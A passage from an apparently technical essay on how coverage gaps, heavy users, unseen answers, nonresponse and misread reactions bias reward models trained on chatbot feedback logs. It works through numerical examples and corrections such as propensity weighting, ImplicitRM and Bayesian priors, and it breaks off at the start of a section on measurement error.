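The log has no record of people who have never tried the assistant. A developer who wants to serve current users can ignore them, but one whose target population is all adults can't. People who stopped using the assistant are harder to ignore, because its answers may be why they left. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users prefer warm answers and 400 prefer plain ones, and that half of the 400 leave because the assistant is too warm. Of the remaining users, 75% prefer warm answers, although nobody has changed their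 mind. Training on that log would make the assistant even warmer.

Data policies exclude many people who use the product. The table compares the rules for personal accounts in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, including the accompanying questions and answers that Google updated in August 2026. "In" means the company may train on the chats.

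| | Ordinary chats | Private mode | What feedback can bring in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In, unless the user opts out | Out | The whole conversation, even after opting out |
| Anthropic | In, if the user allows it | Out | The whole conversation |
| Google | In, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Out | The last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |

By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API. Neither does Anthropic, according to its *Is my data used for training*, though thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback is again an exception. A log of consumer chats therefore probably underrepresents professional tasks.

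Microsoft has published a more detailed list of exclusions for the older version of its Copilot app, which it replaced in August 2026. It does not train on chats from people who use a work account, haven't signed in, are under 18 or have opted out. It also excludes everyone in Brazil, China (except Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. The log can still contain Korean and Vietnamese, but only from people living in other countries.

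Coverage can change suddenly when a company changes its policy. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that until September 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed training on consumer chats only if users had explicitly opted in. If a log spans such a change, an apparent shift in users' preferences may only reflect a change in which users are included.

People who opt out are unlikely to be a random sample of users. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found through interviews that many ChatGPT users wanted to opt out but that the design made it difficult. One route meant losing their chat history, and the other required a form linked from a help article. Those who managed it were probably more determined or better informed than most. OpenAI has since made opting out easier, so the people who opt out now may differ from those who did then.

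The exception for feedback also distorts the log, because conversations from users who have opted out enter it only if they were rated. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations about recipes and 1,000 about legal problems. All the recipe conversations come from users who allow training, but half the legal ones come from users who have opted out. If users rate 1% of each kind, the log holds 1,000 recipe conversations with 10 ratings and 505 legal conversations with 10 ratings. Users are equally likely to rate either topic, yet legal conversations seem to be rated twice as often. A reward model could wrongly treat the difference as an effect of the cautious style of legal answers.

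### The size of the bias

Let U be the share of use that the log does not cover, and let m_c and m_u be the averages of some quantity for covered and uncovered use. The true average is (1 − U)·m_c + U·m_u, and the log gives m_c. Subtracting one from the other leaves

coverage bias = U · (m_c − m_u)

Suppose that the log misses 40% of use, that everyone uses the assistant equally often, and that 60% of covered users and 40% of uncovered users prefer warm answers. The estimate from the log is 60%, but the true figure is 52%. The bias of 8 points is the uncovered share (0.4) times the difference between the two groups (20 points).

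In practice a developer knows m_c and perhaps U, but not m_u. Without assumptions about uncovered users, the true share could be anywhere from 36% (if none of them prefer warm answers) to 76% (if all of them do). The developer could conclude from the log alone that a majority prefers warm answers only if the log covered more than 83% of use.

An eight-point error in the log can become much larger after training. A reward model that exactly fits the log's 60–40 split gives warm answers a reward 0.41 higher than plain ones, while the true 52–48 split would give a difference of 0.08. If the original model writes warm and plain answers equally often and β is 0.1, training on the log raises the share of warm answers to 98%, compared with 69% for training on the true split.

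Whether this happens depends on why the averages differ. Covered and uncovered users may disagree about the same answers, or they may agree but bring different tasks. Suppose both groups prefer warm answers in 70% of personal chats and 30% of work tasks, and that personal chats make up 75% of covered use and 25% of uncovered use. The averages are again 60% and 40%, but a reward model that takes the prompt into account can learn the right preference for each task. The missing work tasks only make its estimates less precise. If the groups instead disagree about the same answer to the same prompt, the log contains no information about the uncovered group's view.

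### Counting some people many times

A log can also include entries that don't belong in it. Sen and colleagues point out that bots and businesses act as users on online platforms, and that one person may have several accounts. The formula for the resulting bias is similar: multiply the share of entries that don't belong by the difference between their average and the average of the rest. If people send another message after 60% of answers and bots always do, the rate in a log where bots receive 5% of the answers is 62%.

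Heavy users belong in the log, but they count many times when the unit is the message. WildChat, a public dataset from a chatbot service built on ChatGPT, is an extreme case. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counted 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had just one. Only 837 users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of them averaged 418 conversations. If that average holds for all 837, then 0.03% of users produced about 7% of the conversations.

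Conversations per user have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 248. Those figures are possible only if at least one "user" had more than 34,000 conversations, which is over 40 a day for the nearly two years the service had been running. That "user" was probably a program or a connection that many people shared.

How much the weighting matters depends on whether heavy users want different things. If n is a user's number of messages, with average n̄, and m is that user's average approval of some style, then

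per-message average − per-person average = Cov(n, m) / n̄

When heavy and light users have the same tastes, the covariance is zero and the two averages are equal. In the earlier example, the heaviest tenth of users sent half the messages and liked chatty answers more than other users did, so the two averages differed by 12 points.

Developers already limit other kinds of over-counting. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta allows no character to supply more than 3% of the conversations it selects for training, and it adjusts the mix of regions and languages to match either its traffic or a chosen target. The paper's list of main constraints does not include a cap per user, so a character's most active users could still be over-represented.

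### Answers the assistant never gave

Even a log that covered everybody would contain only the answers the deployed assistant gave. If the assistant always responds warmly to grieving users, the log can't show how they would have reacted to a plain, practical answer. This gap matters during training, when the assistant starts to write answers unlike those in the log and the reward model has to extrapolate.

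Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as a problem of causal inference. They treat the prompt and a pair of answers as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the person's choice between the answers as the outcome. Each person has a potential choice for every pair they might have seen, but researchers observe only the choice for the pair they did see. Three assumptions are enough to recover average potential choices from the observed ones:

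- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make for that pair.
- *Unconfoundedness*: which texts people see is unrelated to what they would prefer.
- *Positivity*, or overlap once the analysis takes differences between users into account: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Text data cannot satisfy positivity in its literal form, because there are far more possible answers than any log could hold. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker requirement, that every combination of the features people care about can appear. Even this requirement often fails. For example, complete answers tend to be long, so a log may have too few short, complete ones to show whether users value length or completeness.

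They tested the effect on a public dataset, UltraFeedback, whose answers have scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three-quarters of the instruction score, then trained reward models on sets in which the two scores were more or less strongly correlated:

| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on new answers with the same correlation | Accuracy on answers with a negative correlation |
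|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested a reward model only on held-out conversations from the same log would get numbers like those in the middle column and see almost nothing wrong. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the problem is not confined to artificial data. More data would eventually help in all four rows, because some answers still break the pattern, but it would not help if the correlation were perfect.

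### When the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer

Users choose what to ask an assistant, and whatever leads them to ask it may also affect which answers they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers. Their expertise is a confounder because it influences both the answers they see and how they judge them. Comparing two answers to the same prompt does not remove this confounding, because people who write one kind of prompt still differ from those who write another.

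This does no harm as long as only experts ask expert questions, but it causes problems when patients ask similar questions and the reward model has no information about who is asking. Suppose 80% of clinicians and 20% of patients prefer the technical answer to a question that both ask. If clinicians write 90% of these prompts in the log, the technical answer is preferred 74% of the time. If their hospitals then buy business accounts whose contracts keep clinicians' prompts out of the log, and the clinicians' share falls to 10%, the technical answer is preferred only 26% of the time, which reverses its reward.

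Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a similar case with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. Annotators had judged answers to the first kind of prompt for helpfulness and answers to the second for harmlessness. They added synthetic labels for the missing combinations so that they could vary how often the judge's objective matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always.

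When objective and prompt type always matched in the training data, every reward model tested scored just under 55% on the combinations it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched cases. It also improved when the model learned a shared description of the answers with a separate score for each objective, and improved further when training discouraged that description from revealing the objective. But these models received each judge's objective as a label. Logs rarely contain such labels, and the paper acknowledges that developers would have to infer objectives from users' explanations or past behaviour.

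### Later conversations and Hindi prompts

Meta's work on its characters provides two examples from a real product. Both are based on annotators' preferences rather than hearts or other behavioural logs, but a reward model trained on logs is subject to the same gaps.

Nie and colleagues trained successive reward models between September and December 2024 and tested each on batches of comparisons that annotators made later. In some batches, the annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation. In others, they chatted with a character themselves and compared two replies at every turn. The reward models picked the preferred reply roughly 55–60% of the time for existing conversations, but only 50–55% of the time for interactive chats, barely better than chance.

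Even on interactive chats from its own period, the September model was only 61% accurate. Its accuracy fell about ten points, to between 50% and 51%, on later ones. Adding the new comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on December's interactive chats from 55% for the November model to 67% for the model whose training included the December batch. Meta had kept its guidelines for annotators largely constant, so a change of instructions is an unlikely cause of the fall. The test does not distinguish the effects of changes in the characters, the replies and the annotators.

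Including recent conversations in the training data also affected how much people used the model. Meta trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions, and compared them in an A/B test. The copy trained on recent prompts increased engagement among active users by 10.6% and the measure of how many users were active by 1.6%.

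In the other example, Meta's model often replied in English to people who were chatting in Hindi, or added English translations that nobody had requested. The reward model scored English answers to Hindi prompts higher than Hindi ones. Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct this, and trained the assistant on examples built from failures in live traffic. On a deliberately difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

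A shortage of good Hindi comparisons would explain the bias, and the repair is consistent with that explanation, but Nie and colleagues do not establish the cause. They applied both remedies, so we can't tell how much the new preference pairs achieved alone. The episode does count in favour of logs, because Meta built its corrective data from failures in conversations with real users.

### Checking coverage

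A company needs an outside source to learn about people missing from its records. A survey of the general population can reach non-users and former users, and can show them pairs of answers to judge. But respondents may misreport how much they use AI, and Karnam and colleagues note that embarrassment leads to systematic underreporting. Web-tracking panels avoid this problem because their members install software that records the pages they visit. However, Bosch Jover and Revilla (2022), in *When survey science met web tracking*, found signs of bias in such data too, and a list of visited pages does not show what anyone thought of an answer.

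Users can also donate their histories. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users who requested their data under European privacy law and shared 825,000 exchanges. They compared the donors with 300 WildChat users who met the same activity minimum. Donors averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation and WildChat users 2.6, so a developer who relied on WildChat would miss many of the longer conversations people have elsewhere. But donors needed at least 100 conversations to take part, only four were 65 or older, and their data probably also lack private-mode chats, which leave no history.

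A company's analysts can compare users who allow training with users who don't, using whatever aggregate data the policy permits, which might include country, subscription, message length and how often people return. Google, for instance, states that its Gemini settings do not control the processing of chats into anonymized data for improving its services. A large difference between the groups suggests coverage error, but similar totals are only weak evidence against it, because two groups can send the same number of messages and want different answers.

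OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations, so analysts could make a more direct comparison where the policy allows it. They could compare the reactions of people who later opted out with those of people who never did, using a period before any of them had opted out. This would miss everyone who opted out on the first day, and any change of taste that came with the decision.

A relatively easy check is to recompute the results with one vote per person. The analyst averages each user's reactions, then averages across users, and sees whether the preferred style changes. The result is noisier because someone with a single reaction counts as much as someone with hundreds. The method still counts a person with two accounts as two people and everyone sharing an account as one person, and it leaves out anyone missing from the log. Privacy measures can also make it impossible. Anthropic, for example,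 separates feedback from the user's identity before using it.

For missing answers, the developer can show a small random share of users an answer the assistant would seldom give, and record the probability of showing it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend such experiments over passive collection. Because hearts are so rare, the experiment has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a style raises the share of answers that get a heart from 0.10% to 0.12%, a developer needs roughly 200,000 of the unusual answers. If those are 1% of traffic, that means 20 million answers in all. The developer would need far fewer if it asked users for a judgement each time.

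Such an experiment covers only the alternatives that its designers thought to include and that are safe to show. It also does not remove confounding by user, because people still write their own prompts. For example, researchers can learn how patients judge the answer to a clinician's question only by showing it to patients.

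## Nonresponse: who reacts, and to which answers

Even if a log covered every user and every kind of answer, most answers would get no reaction. Nonresponse error arises when the users who react are different from those who could have reacted but didn't. It can make the worse of two answers look like the better one, and the statistical methods that correct it need information that the log does not contain.

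### Satisfaction and the act of reacting

For a user to leave a heart, the answer has to satisfy them and they have to bother to tap. Write q for the probability that answer y to prompt x satisfies the user. If only satisfied users leave hearts, the reaction propensity that matters is theirs, so let e be the probability that a satisfied user taps. Then

P(heart | x, y) = q(x, y) · e(x, y)

This model leaves out accidental taps and hearts that mean something else, which are measurement errors. Here it is for a plain style and a warm one:

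| | Plain answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 70% | 60% |
| Satisfied users who tap | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Answers with a heart | 0.35% | 0.90% |
| Satisfied users among those who stay silent | 69.9% | 59.6% |

Plain answers satisfy more people, but warm ones get more than twice as many hearts. A reward model fitted to the hearts scores warm answers 0.95 higher than plain ones, while one fitted to satisfaction would score them 0.44 lower. If the original model writes both styles equally often and β is 1, training on hearts raises the share of warm answers from 50% to 72%, while training on satisfaction would lower it to 39%.

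A much smaller difference in propensity would also reverse the ranking. Plain answers satisfy 1.17 times as many users, so warm answers get more hearts if their satisfied users are over 17% more likely to tap. The closer two answers are in quality, the smaller the difference needed to reverse their ranking.

When hearts are rare, the reward model's score is close to ln q + ln e, where e is the propensity to react and ln e is the error. This error passes the covariance test if the propensity is the same for every answer to a prompt, since it then adds the same amount to each score, but it fails if the propensity rises with the warmth of the answer.

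The last row of the table shows why silence is not a negative judgement. A developer who labels every answer without a heart as 0 is wrong about 70% of the silent plain answers. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data like this, in which some positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. Medical records are one of its examples. They list diagnosed diseases, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it.

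Treating silence as a 0 can still give the right ranking. If satisfied users tap the heart at the same rate c whatever the answer, the heart rate is c times the satisfaction rate q, so the better answer gets more hearts. The ranking is also right if c depends only on q and rises with it. It can be wrong when something other than q affects c.

Strength of feeling can affect which answers get reactions. Suppose one answer delights 30% of users and annoys the rest, while another mildly satisfies everyone. If delighted users tap the heart 3% of the time and mildly satisfied users 0.2%, the divisive answer gets a heart 0.9% of the time and the other 0.2%. The point in the conversation also matters, as when users gave hearts to goodbyes in Meta's experiment.

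Users also differ in how often they tap the heart when satisfied, and this can reverse a ranking even if each user is equally likely to tap for any answer that satisfies them. Suppose half of all users tap 2% of the time when satisfied and the other half 0.1%. Warm answers satisfy 80% of the frequent tappers and 40% of the others, while plain answers satisfy 50% and 80%. Overall, plain answers satisfy more people (65% against 60%), but warm answers get more hearts (0.82% against 0.54%). This happens because warm answers satisfy more of the frequent tappers, which raises the average propensity to tap among satisfied users. An analyst estimating this propensity therefore needs to know about both the user and the answer.

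### What a million reactions are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an average taken over a self-selected sample. It needs reactions that can go either way, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Let G be 1 if an answer satisfied its user and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the user reacted. The satisfaction rate among reactions is the average of R·G divided by f, the share of answers with a reaction. Subtracting the average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f, which can be rewritten as

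error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Here ρ is the correlation between reacting and being satisfied, and σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction across all answers. The formula holds for any sample, random or not, if the recorded judgements are correct.

Suppose that users react to 0.1% of a billion answers, the rate at which Meta AI's users leave hearts, and that ρ is 0.005. The square root is 31.6. If the true satisfaction rate is 60%, σ is 0.49 and the error is 7.7 percentage points, so the reactions suggest that 67.7% of answers satisfied their users. A simple random sample would have the same mean squared error if its size were about

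f / ((1 − f) · ρ²) = 40

The million reactions therefore carry as much information about average satisfaction as 40 random answers with an honest verdict on each.

Even a correlation as small as 0.005 means here that 0.113% of satisfied users react, compared with 0.081% of dissatisfied users. Such a difference could easily arise by accident. Ten times as many answers would bring ten times as many reactions but leave the error at 7.7 points. A more visible button that multiplied both rates by the same factor would also leave the error unchanged, because satisfied users would still be 1.4 times as likely to react as dissatisfied users. The correlation would rise and cancel the benefit of the higher reaction rate.

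Nobody can calculate ρ from the reactions alone, because everyone who reacted has R = 1. Researchers can calculate it when the truth is known later, as after an election. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large survey before the 2016 US election and planning to vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, responses from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

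Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the formula to the same survey series and found that the pattern persisted in 2024. The pollsters had matched 60,000 respondents to American adults on characteristics such as gender and race, yet the correlation for Trump voters, after an adjustment for turnout, was still −0.0030. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were as informative as 19 random ones, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as 17. These two figures probably exaggerate the effect of nonresponse, since they compare all the adults in the survey with the people who actually voted, but they illustrate how little the number of responses can matter.

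*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccination in India with the government's records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, had an average error of 37%. The smaller survey, with about 2,700 responses and a more careful design, had an average error of 14%. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of the larger survey project, objects that ρ is hard to interpret when people misreport their own behaviour, because the calculation then attributes measurement error to selection. It also points out that the project's purpose was to detect changes, which a survey may still do well even if its average is inaccurate.

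The second objection also applies to reward models, because training depends on differences between answers, not on their average. A developer can apply Meng's formula to warm and plain answers separately and compare the two errors.

### Three ways to correct for silence

*Inverse propensity weighting* counts each reaction as one divided by its probability. In the example of the two styles, 100,000 plain answers get 350 hearts. Each heart counts as 1/0.005 = 200 satisfied users, which makes 70,000, or 70%. The same number of warm answers get 900 hearts, each counting as 1/0.015 ≈ 66.7 satisfied users, which makes 60,000, or 60%. The weighted totals correctly rank the plain style first, even though the warm style got more hearts.

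To train a reward model in this way, the developer can count each plain answer with a heart as 200 positive examples and −199 negative ones, and each one with no reaction as one negative example. The totals are then 70,000 positives and 30,000 negatives, the same as if every user had rated their answer honestly.

Large weights make the result noisy. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points for plain answers and 2.0 for warm ones, even if the propensities are known exactly. If only one satisfied user in 10,000 taps the heart, each heart counts as 10,000 people. Developers can cap the weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

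Statisticians often summarize the precision lost to weighting as an effective sample size, but the usual version measures only how much the weights vary. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that it does not reflect any remaining selection bias. With the correct weights, the 1,250 hearts have an effective sample size of 939. If the developer wrongly assumes a propensity of 1% for both styles, every heart counts as 100 and the effective sample size is the full 1,250. The satisfaction estimates are then 35% and 90%.

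*Doubly robust estimation* adds a second model, which predicts satisfaction. The analyst starts from the prediction for every answer. Where a user reacted, the analyst adds the difference between the verdict and the prediction, divided by the estimated propensity. If q̂ is the predicted satisfaction and ê the estimated propensity, the average error is

(q̂ − q) · (1 − e/ê)

The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the predicted satisfaction or the estimated response propensity is right. Suppose the true satisfaction rate is 70% but the prediction is 60%, and the true propensity is 0.5% but the estimate is 0.4%. Weighting alone would give 87.5%, while the doubly robust estimate would be 72.5%. When both models are badly wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than using either model alone. If the estimated propensity were 0.1% in this example, the doubly robust estimate would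 be 110%.

The method requires both positive and negative reactions. It also requires that users' decisions to react don't depend on their verdict on the answer, once the analyst has accounted for the prompt, the answer and the user. Hearts fail the first condition because they record only approval. A dissatisfied user who would have tapped the heart on a better answer leaves the same record as someone who never taps it, so the log lacks half of the corrections the method requires.

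*Learning from positive and unlabelled data* estimates how many silent users were satisfied from a log of hearts and silence. If the propensity is a known constant c, dividing the predicted heart rate by c gives the satisfaction rate. To estimate c from the log, researchers usually assume that some identifiable group of cases is certainly positive. An assistant's developer might use conversations in which the user writes "that fixed it". If users leave a heart in 0.5% of them, the estimate of c is 0.5%. But people who say that something worked may also leave hearts more readily than other satisfied users.

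If propensity varies, the developer needs such a group for every kind of answer whose propensity may differ. Bekker and Davis developed a method for this case in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. The method alternates between estimating which silent cases are positive and refitting the models of satisfaction and propensity. The analyst must specify in advance which features can affect propensity. In tests with uneven labelling, *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) found that weighting by propensity predicted better than assuming a constant rate.

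### ImplicitRM and its four hidden groups

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply this approach to reward models. Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts answers by whether they satisfied the user and whether the user was disposed to react. The shares below come from the plain and warm example:

| Hidden group | Recorded as | Plain answers | Warm answers |
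|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, disposed to react | Heart | 0.35% | 0.90% |
| Dissatisfied, disposed to react | Silence | 0.15% | 0.60% |
| Satisfied, not disposed to react | Silence | 69.65% | 59.10% |
| Dissatisfied, not disposed to react | Silence | 29.85% | 39.40% |

A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Two small networks then estimate satisfaction and propensity from that list. For every silent answer, ImplicitRM uses the two estimates to calculate the probability that the answer belongs to each of the three silent groups. Both networks then train on these probabilities as if they were partial labels, and the cycle repeats.

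Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets with known ratings. They split the ratings at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied, simulated reactions, and hid the ratings from the reward model. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. The naive baseline counts silence as dissatisfaction.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
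|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Weighting and doubly robust estimation sometimes did worse than no correction. Both were designed for explicit ratings, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt them by counting silence as dissatisfaction, the mistake ImplicitRM is meant to avoid.

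The researchers also switched off two parts of ImplicitRM, one at a time: its allowance for satisfied users who stay silent, and its estimate of how propensity varies. With one part off, R² fell to 0.244 on HelpSteer and 0.685 on PKU-SafeRLHF. With the other off, it fell to 0.219 and 0.646. These results suggest that both parts help, but it is unclear which helps more because the paper's text and table label the two versions differently.

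The simulation is easier than a real log because satisfied users react at a single uniform rate, so no type of answer has an advantage like the threefold one for warm answers. Counting silence as dissatisfaction then makes every predicted satisfaction rate too low by the same factor. This lowers R² even if the ranking is perfect, so part of ImplicitRM's gain may come from correcting the scale. There is also some evidence of a practical benefit. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rewards, it scored 0.926 on HarmBench, a safety test, with ImplicitRM and 0.838 with the naive baseline. But neither test shows whether ImplicitRM can undo a reversal.

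### One log, two explanations

There is a reason to doubt that any method could do so from hearts alone. Both rows below predict exactly the same log:

| Explanation | Plain answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain is better, but warm draws more taps | 0.70 × 0.005 = 0.35% | 0.60 × 0.015 = 0.90% |
| Warm is better, and both draw taps equally | 0.35 × 0.010 = 0.35% | 0.90 × 0.010 = 0.90% |

The rate of heart reactions identifies only the product of satisfaction and propensity. More data would measure 0.35% and 0.90% more precisely but would not show which row is correct. Bekker and Davis call learning with an unknown propensity an "ill-defined problem" for this reason. They note that a propensity of 1 everywhere, which means treating silence as dissatisfaction, also fits the data perfectly.

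ImplicitRM's cycle has the same problem. Suppose it has reached the second explanation for plain answers, with 35% satisfied and a propensity of 1%. It calculates that 34.8% of the silent users were satisfied. Adding the users who left hearts brings the total back to 35%, so the next round of training has no basis for changing the estimate. The cycle can stop at any combination of satisfaction rate and propensity whose product matches the heart rate. Which one it settles on depends on the networks' starting values and which patterns they learn most easily.

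Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The proof is sound, but a developer who knew those probabilities would already know how many silent users were satisfied. The method is therefore unbiased, as the title claims, only with extra assumptions or outside data. If a developer assumed, for example, that warmth affects satisfaction but not tapping, ImplicitRM would give an answer, but in this case it would be the wrong one.

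In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues combine a correction for mistaken labels, which real logs also contain, with weights based on the probability that users react to a given answer. They report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix, another safety benchmark, and 32.7% on HarmBench. If the developer knows those probabilities, the weights can correct for some answers drawing more reactions than others, but not for dissatisfied users reacting more readily than satisfied ones to the same answer.

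Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with an answer. If 1% of the satisfied users give a thumbs-up and 3% of the dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down, only a third of the reactions are positive. Weights that depend only on the answer don't change that share, because every reaction to the answer gets the same weight.

### Putting the missing information into a prior

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) address this difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. For each topic, they count the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down. These two counts are not enough to determine three unknowns, the satisfaction rate and the reaction rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The researchers therefore add a prior, a range of values they consider plausible before looking at the data. They expect about 7% of satisfied users to react, and dissatisfied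 users to be about 2.5 times as likely to do so.

In the paper's main simulation, the true satisfaction rate was 62%. The raw feedback gave an estimate of 26%, weighting by topic gave 38%, and the model with informative priors gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Over 50 repetitions, the interval contained the true rate every time. Models with vague priors were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

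The correction's success depended heavily on how well the priors matched the simulation. Satisfied users' simulated reaction rates ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged 7%, exactly the centre of the researchers' prior. When they removed the difference in reaction rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the raw feedback was off by 2.5 points and the corrected estimate was off by 12.5, because the prior was correcting for a bias that no longer existed.

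Morandi and Viswanathan argue that developers can set the priors from a dashboard of thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, without any verified ratings. This works only roughly. Suppose 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. If 30% of users are satisfied, dissatisfied users react slightly less readily than satisfied ones, but if 70% are satisfied, dissatisfied users react 4.7 times as readily. The shortcut assumes that about half of users are satisfied, so the prior on reactions depends on a guess about the satisfaction rate the developer is trying to estimate. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their priors are wide enough to cover this uncertainty, which is also why the resulting interval is 34 points wide.

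They say that industry surveys of software, online shopping and help desks find negative feedback 1.5 to 6 times as common as positive feedback, but they don't name the surveys. Even if they did, a prior from another product would be a weak basis for correcting a reward model. Their method also groups prompts by topic and puts all answers to a prompt in the same group, so it can improve an estimate of average satisfaction but can't detect that warm answers draw more reactions than plain ones.

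### Finding out about the silent users

The most direct way for developers to collect the missing information is to request ratings for randomly chosen answers. They might select one answer in 10,000 and ask the user if it helped, whether or not the user has tapped anything.

If everyone replied, about 350 ratings of each style would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 60% satisfaction. The developer could also use the ratings to calculate each style's propensity, which is the chance that a satisfied user taps the heart. Plain answers receive hearts 0.35% of the time and satisfy users 70% of the time, so their propensity is 0.35% divided by 70%, or 0.5%. The same calculation for warm answers gives 1.5%. The developer could then use these propensities to weight the hearts in the whole log, as long as the random ratings covered the features that affect tapping.

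Many people will ignore the question, so nonresponse is still a problem, though a smaller one. Suppose 30% reply and 65% of them are satisfied. The true rate is 19.5% if none of the others are satisfied and 89.5% if all of them are. These worst-case bounds need no assumption about the people who did not reply. With hearts alone, the bounds on satisfaction with plain answers would be 0.35% and 100%. If 70% of those who reply about plain answers are satisfied, and 60% of those who reply about the other answers, more than 91% of people would have to reply for the random ratings to establish, under these bounds, that plain answers are better.

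Such bounds can be wide for ordinary surveys too. Chooi cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski in which allowing for the unknown views of nonrespondents raised a poll's error from about 3% to about 49%. Few analysts would act on the worst case, but the bounds distinguish what the data show from what the analyst assumes.

Following up with users who ignored the question narrows the range of possible satisfaction rates. Of 1,000 users who get a request, 300 reply, and 65% of those are satisfied. The developer picks 100 of the other 700 at random and tries harder to reach them, perhaps with a shorter question or a later reminder, until 80 reply. If half of these are satisfied, the estimate for all 1,000 is 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 50% = 54.5%. This assumes that the 20 who still didn't reply resemble the 80 who did. If they don't, the estimate could be wrong by up to 7 points either way, compared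 with 35 without the follow-up.

The developer can also randomly vary how easy or rewarding it is to react, by giving some users a larger button or a small reward for any rating, and compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups equally satisfied on average, so differences in their reactions come from their propensity to react, provided that the change does not itself affect satisfaction or cause careless taps. According to Chooi, the political scientist Michael Bailey used such randomized treatments to estimate ρ in an Ipsos poll.

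For example, a larger button might raise the share of answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from 1% to 5%, and the positive share of those reactions from 40% to 50%. If everyone who would use the small button would also use the large one, the additional reactions are 52.5% positive. The less eager users were then more satisfied than the eager ones, which suggests that the ordinary log understates satisfaction. Applying this to the 95% of answers that received no reaction even with the larger button is still an extrapolation.

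With hearts alone, the experiment can detect a difference in propensity but cannot measure its level. Suppose the larger button raises the heart rate from 0.35% to 1.4% for plain answers and from 0.90% to 1.8% for warm ones. The advantage of warm answers shrinks from a factor of 2.6 to 1.3. Satisfaction hasn't changed, so the button must have affected the two propensities differently. But for plain answers, satisfaction could be 70%, with propensity rising from 0.5% to 2%, or 35%, with propensity rising from 1% to 4%. The developer needs some direct ratings to determine which is correct.

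The developer need not collect those ratings continuously if users' habits are stable. Chooi corrected the 2024 poll with the average correlation from 2016, which reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. Morandi and Viswanathan likewise suggest measuring reaction habits once and reusing the result until the interface changes. But training on the corrected log changes the assistant's answers, and people who now get warm replies every day may stop giving them hearts. The developer would have to measure propensity again after each round of training to find out.

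## Measurement error in thumbs and other reactions

Even if every user reacted to every answer, a developer would still have to work out what the reactions meant. A user may give a thumbs-up because the answer was correct, because it brought relief, because they agreed with it, to be polite, or because the chat was ending in a good mood. Some of these taps misreport what the user thought of the answer, and others accurately report the user's opinion at that moment, which is not what the developer wants to know.

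### Two errors in one tap

Suppose the target quantity is whether an answer benefits the user. Let B be 1 if it does, let A be 1 if the user approves of the answer on reading it, and let T be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Then

T − B = (A − B) + (T − A)

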